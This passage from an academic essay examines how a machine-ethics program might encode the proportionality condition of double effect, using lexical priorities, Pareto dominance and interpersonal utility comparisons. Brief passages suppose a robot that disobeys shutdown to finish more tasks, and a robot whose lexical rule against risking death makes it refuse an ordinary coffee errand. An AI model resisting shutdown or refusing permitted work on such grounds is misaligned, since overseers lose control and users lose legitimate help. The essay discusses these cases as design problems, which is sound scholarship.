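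The entries add up to 10 for treatment and 11 for chocolate, so a utilitarian doctor hands out the chocolate. Under the Pareto principle, one action is preferable to another only if it does better on some value and worse on none. The principle doesn't rank these two actions, because each does better on one value. Under the superiority relation, the doctor should treat the patient if life is superior to chocolate, because treatment does better on life and worse only on chocolate, the inferior value. The number of patients waiting for chocolate doesn't change this answer.

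If the designer ranks no values, the superiority relation is identical to the Pareto principle. Each ranking the designer adds can settle comparisons that the Pareto principle leaves open, but never overturns a comparison that the principle has settled.

Gervois and colleagues prove that the relation between actions is itself a strict partial order, so two actions can never each be preferable to the other. Among the values on which two actions differ, there is at least one to which none of the others is superior. If that value favours treatment, chocolate cannot be preferable, because a superior value would have to favour chocolate and the two actions do not differ on any superior value. The relation is also transitive, so it cannot produce a circle like the one among the tuberculosis treatments.

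### Comparing the action with refraining

As with levelwise tallying, a designer can turn the superiority relation into a proportionality condition by comparing the action with refraining. The good is proportionate to the harm if acting is preferable.

The table shows the difference that acting makes to each value in the six cases. In the "full ranking", life is superior to limbs, and limbs are superior to freedom from headaches. In the "partial ranking", life and limbs are each superior to freedom from headaches, but neither is superior to the other.

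| Case | Lives | Limbs | Headaches spared | Full ranking | Partial ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | +4 | 0 | 0 | passes | passes |
| Narrow margin | +1 | 0 | 0 | passes | passes |
| Headaches | −1 | 0 | +3,000 | fails | fails |
| Limbs | −1 | +3 | 0 | fails | no preference |
| Reversed numbers | −4 | 0 | 0 | fails | fails |
| Push | +4 | 0 | 0 | passes | passes |

With the full ranking, the test gives the same verdicts as levelwise tallying. It also avoids some of the odd results of a fixed margin. It permits both a harmless pill that cures one headache and a treatment that saves a limb but causes a headache.

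Someone who doubts that a life outweighs any number of limbs might choose the partial ranking as a compromise, but the program then needs a rule for cases in which neither option is preferable. If such actions fail the proportionality condition, the program forbids saving a thousand lives when one person would lose a limb as a result. If they pass, it permits killing a thousand people to save one limb. Both results follow because the relation ignores amounts when it compares two unranked values. Not many people would want a program to follow either rule, though Mangan's wording supports the stricter one, since it requires a reason for permitting the harm and not merely the absence of a reason against it.

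Amounts still matter within a single value. The relation permits killing four people to save five because the total for life rises by one. Gervois and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors don't show an earlier step, which combines the effects on different people into one entry per value. They gave the chocolate 11 by adding eleven small pleasures. If they had entered only the largest single pleasure, the chocolate would have counted as 1, and even the utilitarian sum would have favoured treatment by 10 to 1. A designer could therefore forbid killing to spare people headaches without a strict ranking of values, by not adding up the headaches.

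### Why infinity does not work

Another way to give life priority would be to make saving a life worth infinitely more than preventing a headache. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain why this fails. Their example is a robot that should always obey a shutdown instruction, even if that leaves its work unfinished.

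Suppose the robot's utility includes a fixed bonus for obeying. A finite bonus works if it exceeds anything the robot could gain from a single task. But if disobeying lets the robot complete many tasks, the gains add up, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of them. However, infinity plus 1 is no larger than infinity plus 0, so a robot that obeyed would get the same utility whether it did its other work well or badly.

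A vector avoids both problems. The first entry records whether the robot obeys, and the second records how well it does its tasks. The program compares the second entries only if the first are equal. Similarly, a doctor choosing between two treatments that would both save a patient can choose the one that causes fewer headaches. Benavoli and colleagues call such utilities non-Archimedean. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other amount. Under lexical priority, this does not hold for headaches and lives, because no number of headaches can outweigh a life.

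### Hausner's theorem

It may seem that a program has to abandon the standard theory of rational choice to use vectors like these, but it only has to give up one of the theory's assumptions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's preferences between gambles can be represented by the expected value of a single number if they satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
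- **Transitivity:** if the first of three gambles is at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.

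Lexical priority conflicts with continuity. If the possible outcomes are a pleasant evening, an evening with a headache, and death, continuity implies that some probability of death, with a pleasant evening otherwise, is exactly as bad as a certain headache. With the values used here, that probability is one in a thousand, because a headache is worth 0.001 of a life. Someone who gives life lexical priority denies that any such probability exists.

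Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other three conditions still have an expected-utility representation, but with vectors instead of single numbers. The person compares two options by the first entries of their vectors and moves to the next entry only if there is a tie. If a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1), then a one-in-a-million chance of death is (−0.000001, 0), which is worse than any number of certain headaches.

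Hausner's theorem assumes complete preferences, so it does not cover every version of the superiority relation. A designer who leaves life and limbs unranked, for example, cannot appeal to it.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend the theorem to Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. They also assume that past events do not affect the agent's preferences about the future. The agent then receives a vector of rewards at each step instead of a single number and compares plans by their expected totals, entry by entry.

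They also examine the case of a single disastrous outcome. Under their "Safety First" axiom, a gamble with any chance of the disaster is worse than every gamble without one. Given their other assumptions, two numbers are enough to compare any plans, one for the probability of disaster and one for ordinary rewards. The agent picks the plan with the lowest probability of disaster and considers rewards only to choose between equally safe plans. In one example, an agent has four steps to move between squares, some of which carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting square, it gives up a large reward because the route to it is riskier. From another, both routes are equally risky, so it takes the one with the larger reward.

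Shakerinava and colleagues compare this method with two common alternatives. A designer can add a penalty for risk to the other costs, which gives safety a finite weight, or can set a maximum acceptable risk and minimise the other costs within that limit. In their example, an agent's shortest path crosses a dangerous area. With a penalty, the agent cuts through part of the area, and it can do the same with a maximum risk above zero. With the lexical method, it goes all the way round.

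The lexical method also has a technical advantage over setting a maximum risk. Under certain conditions, the lexical method has a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state that is optimal wherever the agent starts. With a maximum risk, the best fixed rule may depend on the starting point, and the agent may have to choose some actions at random. But Shakerinava and colleagues recommend lexical objectives only where people cannot trade one objective for another, which they think may be less common in practice.

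### Hal and Carla

An experiment by Kolker and colleagues shows how strict priority works when both options put a life at risk. In the experiment, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some in her house, but he does not have permission to take it.

In a simplified version of the problem, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin, he and Carla each have a 25% chance of dying. Taking it reduces the expected number of deaths from 0.84 to 0.5, but shifts some of the danger to Carla.

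The experiment used a more detailed model, in which Hal makes a decision every ten minutes and risks arrest on the way to Carla's house. Kolker and colleagues measured Hal's and Carla's wellbeing separately and gave the planning program different rankings of the two. The program also calculates a "non-acceptability" score for each plan, based on how likely the plan is to lead to outcomes after which someone could fairly object that another plan had better prospects.

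| Ranking | Hal's decision | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | steal the insulin | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Hal first | steal the insulin | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Carla first | wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two utilities gives −10.03 for stealing and −10.21 for waiting, which favours stealing by only 0.18. A slightly greater danger to Carla could reverse that verdict, but not the verdict under either strict ranking. Kolker and colleagues conclude that when Hal takes priority, any chance of saving him justifies the risk to Carla, and when Carla takes priority, Hal must wait because no risk to her is permissible.

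The scores also give no sign of the conflict. When neither person has priority, the theft has a non-acceptability of 0.109, since Hal might take the insulin and die anyway. When Hal has priority, the same theft scores zero, although Carla is in just as much danger. The program discards objections made on Carla's behalf if the plan is better for Hal.

Hardly anyone would rank one person's life above another's in this way, and people who give life priority over headaches don't have to. But the program would treat a ranking of life over headaches the same way, so any chance of saving or losing a life would decide the result.

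### The objection from small risks

In the six cases, everyone knows who will live and who will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that principles devised for cases where the outcome is known are often hard to extend to cases where it is uncertain. For example, the principle that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person does not settle whether it is wrong to take a minuscule risk of killing one.

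Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot told to take the car and fetch a coffee. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so if "do not kill" has lexical priority over running errands, the robot may have to refuse.

The same problem arises for a proportionality test. Suppose a driver can deliver painkillers to the 3,000 people in Headaches, and the trip has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. The net-utility test permits the trip because the expected benefit is 3 and the expected harm is 0.0000001. If the entry for life records expected deaths, the superiority relation forbids the trip however many people have headaches. Yet almost everyone thinks such deliveries are acceptable, including people who would never kill someone to cure headaches.

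In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that lexical theories face three unattractive possibilities. If life takes priority only when a death is certain, the priority is irrelevant to most decisions, because deaths are rarely certain in advance. If it applies to every risk of death, it is absurdly demanding. If it applies only to risks above some threshold, two actions can each be permissible even though doing both is not.

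Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise the problem with a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is permissible to shoot a deliberate killer but not an innocent skier, and the highest acceptable chance of innocence is 5%. If there are two such skiers, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent, it is permissible to shoot either of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so it is not permissible to shoot both.

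A double-effect reasoner with a risk threshold would have the same difficulty. It could approve each of two deliveries separately but reject a plan that contained both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people and not groups. On this view, the evidence must justify shooting each skier, and combining the two risks is a mistake. A program could apply this by checking the risk to each person separately. This is a plausible account of what someone owes to each skier, but it is less suitable for judging whether side effects are proportionate. If a factory's emissions gave each of a thousand people an independent 4% chance of dying, every individual risk would be below the threshold, but about 40 people would die, and the proportionality condition is supposed to take those deaths into account.

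A designer might instead tell the program to ignore any possibility below a certain probability. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously undermines rational decision-making. One difficulty is that the result depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. If the program ignores any possibility less likely than one in a million, it will take into account a two-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. But if the modeller divides the same risk into separate accidents at ten junctions, each with a chance of one in five million, the program will ignore them all.

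Treating small differences in risk as ties does not work either. Suppose the program ignores differences of less than one in a million. Route B is more dangerous than route A by 0.8 in a million but spares someone a headache, so the program ranks B above A. Route C is more dangerous than B by the same amount and spares another headache, so the program ranks C above B. But C is more dangerous than A by 1.6 in a million, so the program ranks A above C. Ignoring small differences in risk therefore allows circular rankings, which the strict superiority relation ruled out.

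A better reply is that refraining also involves risks. Someone with an untreated headache might cause an accident, so delivering painkillers could prevent more deaths than it causes. In that case, a program that compares the expected deaths on both sides would permit the trip. Lexical priority therefore doesn't have to block every action, though the objection may suggest that it does. But the program would consider the 3,000 headaches themselves only if the two tiny risks of death were exactly equal, so in practice it would almost always ignore them.

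*Moral priorities under risk*, however, argues that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that the debate has confused several types of non-consequentialist theory, and proves formal results about what different types can and cannot do. For a programmer, this means that an objection to one rule for handling risk does not rule out every theory that gives life priority.

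A designer willing to give up strict priority could limit total harm instead. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, maximise the average benefit of a change in medical treatment while keeping the expected harm below a fixed limit, even under the worst assumptions consistent with the evidence. In one of their examples, a treatment reduces deaths by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms no women, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21% who would otherwise have lived. Under certain conditions, their method ranks groups by benefit divided by harm. This ratio is 0.28/0.21, or about 1.3, for men and infinite for women, so women receive the treatment first and men receive it only as far as the limit allows.

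Scauda and colleagues call this order "lexical", but it ranks groups of patients, not kinds of good. They measure benefit and harm on the same scale, so a large enough benefit can justify harm up to the limit. Such a limit would permit delivering painkillers and could forbid the certain death in Headaches. But somebody has to choose the limit, and the program would permit a small risk of death for a trivial benefit whenever the added harm stayed within it.

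Benavoli and colleagues think lexical priority works best for requirements that are clear and whose consequences people can prepare for. A robot can usually tell whether it is obeying an instruction to shut down, and its designers can make sure that shutting down is safe, just as an aircraft has a pilot who can take over from the autopilot. They think lexical priority is much harder, though not impossible, to apply to vaguer requirements with uncertain results. The proportionality condition is one of these harder cases because it concerns an action's side effects, and an agent can seldom be certain that they won't include a death.

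## The view that a proportionate reason is not a weighing of goods

Several theologians and philosophers deny that the fourth condition calls for comparing an action's good effects with its bad ones, whether by totals, ratios, rankings or strict priorities. If they are right, the condition doesn't require the weights that programmers have been trying to improve.

### Force in proportion to its end

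Aquinas writes, in a passage on self-defence quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an act with a good intention may become unlawful if it is "out of proportion to the end". His example is a man who "uses more than necessary violence" to save his own life. The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez (1983), in *Christian Moral Principles*, argues that Aquinas is comparing the force with its purpose, not the harm to the attacker with the defender's life. Suppose a store owner thinks he could stop two robbers by firing a shotgun at their legs, but fires at their heads instead. He has used disproportionate force, whatever his life is worth compared with theirs. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Unjust Aggressor* gives the same rule, that killing an attacker is unlawful if maiming him would be enough.

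This standard can permit an act even when its total is negative. Thomas Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, holds that someone attacked by a group may kill all of them, however many there are, if nothing less will save her. With five attackers, the total is 1 − 5 = −4, as in Reversed numbers, so the act fails the net-utility test but passes a test of necessary force. Attackers are a special case because they create the danger, whereas the victims in the six cases are bystanders. Still, the example shows that one can apply Aquinas's standard without counting lives.

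### Goods with no common measure

Grisez developed a broader argument against totals with two colleagues. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, look for reasons for acting that need no further reason behind them. They find seven kinds of basic good:

- life and health
- knowledge and the experience of beauty
- skilled work and play
- harmony with other people
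- inner peace
- consistency between a person's conscience and conduct
- harmony with God or another source of meaning beyond the human

If a single scale could measure all seven basic goods, they would either be the same kind of thing, and so not seven kinds of good, or owe their value to something more basic, and so not be basic. Grisez and colleagues conclude that the goods are incommensurable, and that no basic good, considered as such, is better than another. The argument depends on the claim that these goods are basic and distinct, and Shea (2022) reports that natural law theorists disagree about whether such goods can be compared at all.

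Most of the six cases set lives against lives, which belong to one category, and Grisez and colleagues have a second thesis that covers such cases. Someone choosing between a holiday at the beach and one in the mountains may have the same reasons for wanting either, but each offers something the other lacks. Likewise, the five survivors in Diversion do not include the person on the side track, so what the bystander gains does not contain what is lost.

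A defender of totals can answer that one option may be better than another without containing every good found in the other. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, calls two things incommensurable if no common scale of units can measure them precisely, and incomparable if they cannot be compared at all. Incommensurability does not imply incomparability, so someone with no unit for the value of a life could still judge that five deaths are worse than one. Incommensurability in Chang's sense therefore counts against HERA's utilities, but not against every ordinal comparison.

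The Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick, who defended weighing, thought that people make goods commensurable by choosing. When they go to war for their freedom, they show that they will sacrifice lives for it. Grisez agrees that a choice creates a ranking but objects that the ranking comes too late, because a method of moral judgement should let people work out what is right before they choose. The same objection applies to a modeller who values a limb at 0.4 of a life, because the modeller chose the number rather than measuring it. Grisez also discusses a 1983 proposal by Garth Hallett to assign numbers to all the relevant values and do the arithmetic, which is roughly what HERA does. He thinks Hallett's proposal amounts to relying on intuition.

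### Side effects and fairness

McCormick asked what a proportionate reason could be if it did not involve weighing goods. Grisez replied that the older moralists may sometimes have slipped into weighing but often had other moral duties in mind, such as fairness. Suppose a doctor is willing to give patients a treatment whose harsh side effects he would not accept for his own family. He lacks a proportionate reason because he is partial, and one can see this without comparing the side effects with the cure.

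Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, describe a man who drives home woozy from a party to save cab fare and runs someone down. He did not intend to hit anyone, so he has not broken the rule against intentional killing, but he has been negligent. If his hostess had suffered a heart attack and he were driving her to hospital, taking the same risk might be reasonable.

Someone who favours weighing will say that the hostess's life outweighs the risk but the cab fare does not. Finnis and colleagues could reply with a judgement about fairness, that people would accept this risk from a driver in an emergency but not from one saving money. They offer no general procedure for such judgements, and they acknowledge that Catholic moral theology has not yet sufficiently studied how to evaluate side effects.

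A program could check for the doctor's fault by swapping the people affected and testing whether its verdict stays the same. Its model would have to specify who bears each harm, and Lindner and colleagues list the absence of agents from HERA's models as a limitation. The test would also detect only favouritism, so a program that permitted killing any five people to save any one would pass.

Grisez's idea of fairness is more demanding, since it applies to what people do not want done to themselves. But few people would agree to be the person on the side track, so a program that tested only whether the agent would accept the victim's fate would forbid Diversion as well as Headaches.

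### Knauer and the proportionalists

The theologian Peter Knauer took almost the opposite view and made proportionate reason the centre of the doctrine. His article appeared in French in 1965 and in English in 1967, as *The Hermeneutic Function of the Principle of Double Effect*. Cavanaugh (1995) dates the start of proportionalism, a movement within Catholic moral theology, to this article.

Knauer argued that nobody can tell whether an act's evil effect is direct or indirect without first asking whether the agent has a proportionate reason. If she has one, the evil counts as indirect. The fourth condition, proportionate reason, therefore helps determine whether an act meets the others.

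Knauer's approach has some appeal in medicine. A surgeon may amputate an infected leg to save a patient's life. If a modeller marks the loss of the leg as bad and as a cause of the patient's survival, HERA's means condition forbids the operation, although hardly anyone would object to it. Knauer's approach permits it because saving the patient is a proportionate reason for removing the leg.

Critics object that the other conditions are then redundant. Cataldo insists that in the Catholic tradition the four conditions are parts of a whole and an act must meet every one. In a program built on Knauer's principle, the means condition could never change a verdict, because any action with a proportionate reason would satisfy it. For example, if Push's total of 4 is a proportionate reason, the death counts as indirect and the program permits the push.

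Proportionalists do not have to accept that total. Some include honesty and justice among the values at stake, so they could say that 5 − 1 leaves out the injustice of using someone's body to stop a trolley. A modeller would then need to assign a number to that injustice, and the verdict could depend on the number chosen.

John Paul II rejected proportionalism in his 1993 encyclical *Veritatis splendor*. As Finnis and colleagues explain, he condemned the claim that no kind of act can be judged wrong without considering the agent's further intentions and all the foreseeable consequences.

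The two sides also dispute the history. Knauer held that the doctrine had changed since Aquinas. Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning from Jean Pierre Gury to Peter Knauer*, agrees but argues that proportionalism continues the later Jesuit manuals rather than recovering Aquinas's view. Macias sides with recent critics who doubt that the doctrine began with Aquinas's article on self-defence.

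### Avoiding needless harm

Aquinas's standard is easier to program than fairness. Suppose a trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can turn it onto either of two side tracks, with one person on the first and four on the second. The net-utility test permits both, as it does in Diversion and Narrow margin. A least-harm requirement forbids an action if an alternative would achieve the same good with less harm. Turning the trolley onto either track saves the same five people, so the requirement rules out the second. To apply it, the program only has to treat four deaths as worse than one, without assigning a value to a life or weighing lives against any other good.

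Sometimes the program doesn't have to compare different people. Suppose a bystander can divert the trolley onto a single side track, where it will hit one person, and then three more unless the bystander also applies a brake. Leaving the brake off kills the same person and three others for no benefit. If the choice were between killing one person and killing four others, the program would have to judge that the four deaths are worse than the one.

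A small extra benefit can make the requirement useless. If the track with four people on it is quieter, and using it would spare a nearby resident a headache, the two options no longer achieve the same good. Hurka's broader version would handle this. He compares the relevant effects of each option with those of doing nothing, and rejects a war that does significant extra harm for an insignificant benefit that diplomacy would not bring. But deciding which benefits are insignificant requires weighing goods again.

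Checking the requirement also takes more computation than adding up goods and harms, because a program has to search for other plans to show that the harm is necessary.

Even a perfect search for less harmful options would not rule out any of the six cases, because each assumes that none exists. In the headache case, killing one person is the only way to spare the 3,000 their headaches. The least-harm requirement can therefore supplement a proportionality test but not replace it.

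### Pareto dominance in HERA

HERA's Pareto principle also avoids weighing. It takes from the utilities only whether each consequence is good or bad. One option dominates another if it meets three conditions:

1. It has every good consequence that the other has.
2. It has a good consequence that the other lacks, or avoids a bad consequence that the other has.
3. It has no bad consequence that the other lacks.

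The principle permits any option that no other option dominates. In HERA's trolley case, refraining has one good consequence, that the person on the side track does not die. Throwing the switch lacks this consequence, so it does not dominate refraining. The five die if the agent refrains, so refraining does not dominate throwing the switch either, and the principle permits both options.

In the boat case, throwing the biggest person overboard saves the other three, and he would drown anyway. Throwing him therefore dominates refraining, so the principle forbids the crew to refrain. This depends on recording his death as the same consequence in both options. If the modeller listed "dies by being thrown overboard" separately from "drowns with the ship", neither option would dominate and the principle would permit either.

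Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, defend a similar principle: if one thing is better than another in some respect and at least as good in every other, it is better overall. They consider this the minimum for anyone who believes in several kinds of value, and they note that it does not apply when values conflict. An action with a good effect and a bad one usually involves such a conflict, so refraining can never dominate an action that achieves some good that refraining does not, however much harm the action does.

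The Pareto principle may not settle which option is better, even when the answer seems obvious. If HERA's robot treats both cakes and deaths as bad, the principle permits either baking a cake or killing three people, because each option avoids the other's bad consequence.

In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, Bentzen (2016) proposed a stricter version: an action should make things better for most of the people involved and worse for nobody. Bentzen, who also worked on HERA, thought this suited robots in most civilian settings, including self-driving vehicles. He reserved double effect, and in very remote cases utilitarianism, for disasters and war. The stricter version forbids the action in all six cases, because in each one somebody dies who would otherwise have lived. The rule is reasonable for a delivery robot, but it makes the proportionality condition redundant.

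### Goods that do not count

Hurka's main proposal is to restrict which goods can justify a harm. Suppose a country in a recession has a just cause for war, and the war would revive its economy, as the Second World War ended the Depression. Hurka thinks this benefit is real but cannot help make the war proportionate, because economic goods cannot justify killing. He counts only the goods contained in the war's just causes.

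Some of these goods count only alongside others. For example, Hurka thinks most people would not have accepted a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of Afghan women. But once the Taliban's harbouring of terrorists provided a sufficient cause, the improvement in women's lives counted in the war's favour. A program could represent this with two lists, one of goods that can justify a harm on their own and one of goods that count only when something on the first list is at stake. Philosophers still dispute whether goods outside the just cause can ever count, and McMahan (2014) takes up the question in a debate with Frances Kamm.

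In Headaches, a program with a filter of this kind would remove the spared headaches before making any comparison. That leaves one death and no relevant benefit, so the action fails whether there are 3,000 headaches or three billion. Hurka holds that not even a million people may kill in self-defence to save themselves from being tickled, and compares this with what Kamm calls an "irrelevant utility". If sparing them that discomfort cannot justify killing the person responsible, it should not justify killing a bystander.

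Which goods pass the filter has to depend on the harm. Hurka thinks a large enough group might be permitted to break an assailant's arm to avoid being tickled, although one person might not. A single list of relevant goods would therefore be too crude, so the modeller would have to specify which goods can count against which harms.

Hurka applies no such restriction to harms. A war's economic damage counts against it, even though its economic benefits do not count in its favour. Combining Hurka's filter with the net-utility test could therefore give bad results. Suppose a rescue saves one life and gives 3,000 people a headache, and each headache counts as a thousandth of a life. The total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the program would let the person die. Hurka does not add up harms in this way, but a programmer who did would need to filter harms as well as benefits.

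Some comparison is still needed after filtering. In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), Hurka gives more weight to the harms that an act directly causes than to its benefits, much as a ratio test does. The filter can be combined with any of the earlier tests and removes some of their worst results. It also helps the program apply the least-harm requirement. Once the resident's headache no longer counts, diverting to either side track achieves the same relevant good, so the program can again rule out the track with four people on it.

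### Hard cases and the verdict "undetermined"

The table shows what each test implies for the six cases when used alone.

| Case | Least harm | Filter on relevant goods | HERA's Pareto principle | Bentzen's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | passes | undecided | passes | fails |
| Narrow margin | passes | undecided | passes | fails |
| Headaches | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Limbs | passes | depends on the filter | passes | fails |
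| Reversed numbers | passes | undecided | passes | fails |
| Push | passes | undecided | passes | fails |

None of these tests distinguishes Diversion from Reversed numbers, which is a serious weakness in an account of proportion. Chang argues that nobody can justify a choice between alternatives that cannot be compared. Andersson and Herlitz (2022) make a similar point about moral theories in *Value Incommensurability*. If neither of two options is better and they are not equally good, a theory that requires people to bring about the best outcome, or to do what they have most reason to do, gives no guidance.

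Hurka accepts part of this objection. He thinks the considerations for and against a defensive war, such as self-government and death, are too different to reduce to a common value, and he leaves the comparison to intuition. He thinks the answer is intuitively clear in extreme cases, such as risking a nuclear war to defend Czechoslovakia in 1968, but not in many intermediate ones.

Defenders can reply that a double-effect reasoner need not decide every case. It can forbid needless harm, ignore irrelevant benefits, and return "undetermined" for whatever remains, leaving the decision to a person. Lindner and colleagues give HERA several principles partly so that a robot can hesitate and ask people what they think is right when the principles conflict. They cite a study by Kuhnert, Lindner, Bentzen and Ragni (2017), in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflicted in exactly those cases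 that people rated as morally difficult.

However, this disagreement is too sensitive a signal for when to ask a person. The Pareto principle permits both options in all six cases, while the utilitarian principle permits only one. The robot would ask for help even with Reversed numbers, where few people need to think about whether to kill five to save one.

A test that Andersson and Herlitz take from the philosopher Joseph Raz could make the questions more useful. Suppose a hospital ethicist judges that saving three limbs is neither better nor worse than saving one life. The program then asks her to compare saving the life with saving three limbs and sparing someone a headache. If the original options were equally good, the small improvement should make the limbs the better choice. If she still thinks neither is better, the original options are incommensurable in Raz's sense. Levelwise tallying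 cannot distinguish these cases because it treats every tie as exact equality.

Referring a case to a person also takes time. A program that returns "undetermined" while a trolley approaches will in practice let the five die, so its designer has to choose a default.

One option is to ask people to decide beforehand. Grisez allows that earlier commitments can settle what someone should do when a comparison of goods cannot, and Andersson and Herlitz mention consistency with one's previous choices as a possible criterion. A hospital could decide in advance which patients its emergency system should treat first. The system would then follow that commitment without calculating which outcome was better, but only in the kinds of cases somebody had foreseen.

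## Whether harms and benefits to different people can be added

Every test that separates Diversion from Reversed numbers compares what some people gain with what others lose, which economists call an interpersonal comparison. Nobody has an instrument for measuring two people's welfare on one scale, and a person's own choices reveal less about their welfare than most of the tests assume.

### What each test assumes about people

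Suppose an action would help Ann and harm Ben, and their choices between gambles give these utilities:

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Act | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Acting raises the total by 1 compared with refraining, so it passes the net-utility test. But choices between gambles fix only an interval scale, so the unit and the zero are conventions. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 3 gives 12 and 9, which describe the same preferences. Ann still gains 2, but Ben now loses 3, so acting lowers the total by 1 and fails the test. Adding gains and losses therefore makes sense only if a unit of Ann's utility is worth as much as a unit of Ben's.

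The sum of gains and losses does not need a common zero. If we subtract 10 from both of Ben's original utilities, they become −6 and −7. He still loses 1 by the action, and the total still rises by 1. However, the total after acting changes from 5 to −5. The planning version of HERA checks whether the final state has positive utility, so its verdict would reverse. Such a check needs a fixed zero as well as a common unit. The means condition also needs a zero, because it depends on which facts are bad.

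To rank harms to different people, we must be able to compare their levels. We need to know that Ben's lost limb is worse than Ann's headache, but we don't need to know by how much. If the limb counts as −400 and the headache as −1, multiplying both people's utilities by the same positive number preserves the order, but dividing only Ben's by 1,000 turns his loss into −0.4 and reverses the order.

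| Test | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Gains minus losses above zero, or a ratio of gains to losses | a common unit |
| Gains minus losses above a fixed margin | a common unit of a fixed size |
| Total utility of the final state above zero | a common unit and a fixed zero |
| Ranking of harms and benefits | comparable levels |
| Pareto principle | no comparison between people |

Amartya Sen developed this way of classifying rules in 1970, by asking which changes of scale leave their rankings unchanged. In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers used it to prove a result that supports adding. Suppose we can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses but not how well off they are. Suppose also that a rule treats everyone alike, ranks one option above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and compares any two options using only people's utilities in those options. If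 the rule ranks every set of options consistently, it must rank them by total utility. This is a strong argument for adding if we already have a common unit, but it does not provide one. In the six cases, the unit comes from stipulating that each person's life counts as 1.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it, if individuals and a social planner all have expected-utility preferences, the Pareto principle makes the planner's evaluation utilitarian. The planner has to rank gambles by the expected value of some number, as a rational individual would, and has to agree with the individuals whenever they all agree. The planner's number must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

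*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility and *a*₁ is the weight it receives. The result is surprising because neither requirement mentions adding.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Harsanyi's theorem does not identify the weights. If we triple Ben's utilities and divide his weight by 3, the planner's ranking stays the same. The theorem avoids the rescaling problem by leaving the comparison between Ann and Ben to whoever chooses the weights.

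*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* examines one way to choose them, relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility to run from 0 at their worst outcome to 1 at their best. The verdict then depends on which outcomes are included. If only the two outcomes in Headaches are included, each sufferer's utility is 0 with a headache and 1 without one, and the victim's is 0 if killed and 1 if alive. A headache then counts for as much as a death, and the action passes by 3,000 to 1. If everyone's range also includes their own death, a headache counts for very little. Both versions treat people equally, but only the second takes account of how much more the victim has to lose than each sufferer.

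The simpler argument for adding, that numbers plainly matter in Diversion and Reversed numbers, needs no theorem.

### Taurek's coin and Scanlon's complaints

The philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers matter in themselves. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines having a drug that can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who each need a fifth. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance. Each of the five would lose only his own life, so nobody would suffer the loss of five lives. Likewise, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

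Taurek's coin toss conflicts with Harsanyi's requirements. The expected value of a toss lies between the values of its two outcomes, so Harsanyi's planner can never think the toss better than both. Anyone who tosses the coin because it is fairer must deny that a planner should rank gambles by expected value. Denying this is reasonable, but it does not make the number of deaths irrelevant, since one could value fair chances and still think five deaths worse than one.

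T. M. Scanlon's objection to adding is more moderate. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he tests moral principles by asking whether any individual could reasonably reject them, which means comparing people's complaints one at a time. In his best-known example, quoted in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025), equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a man called Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should not wait, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

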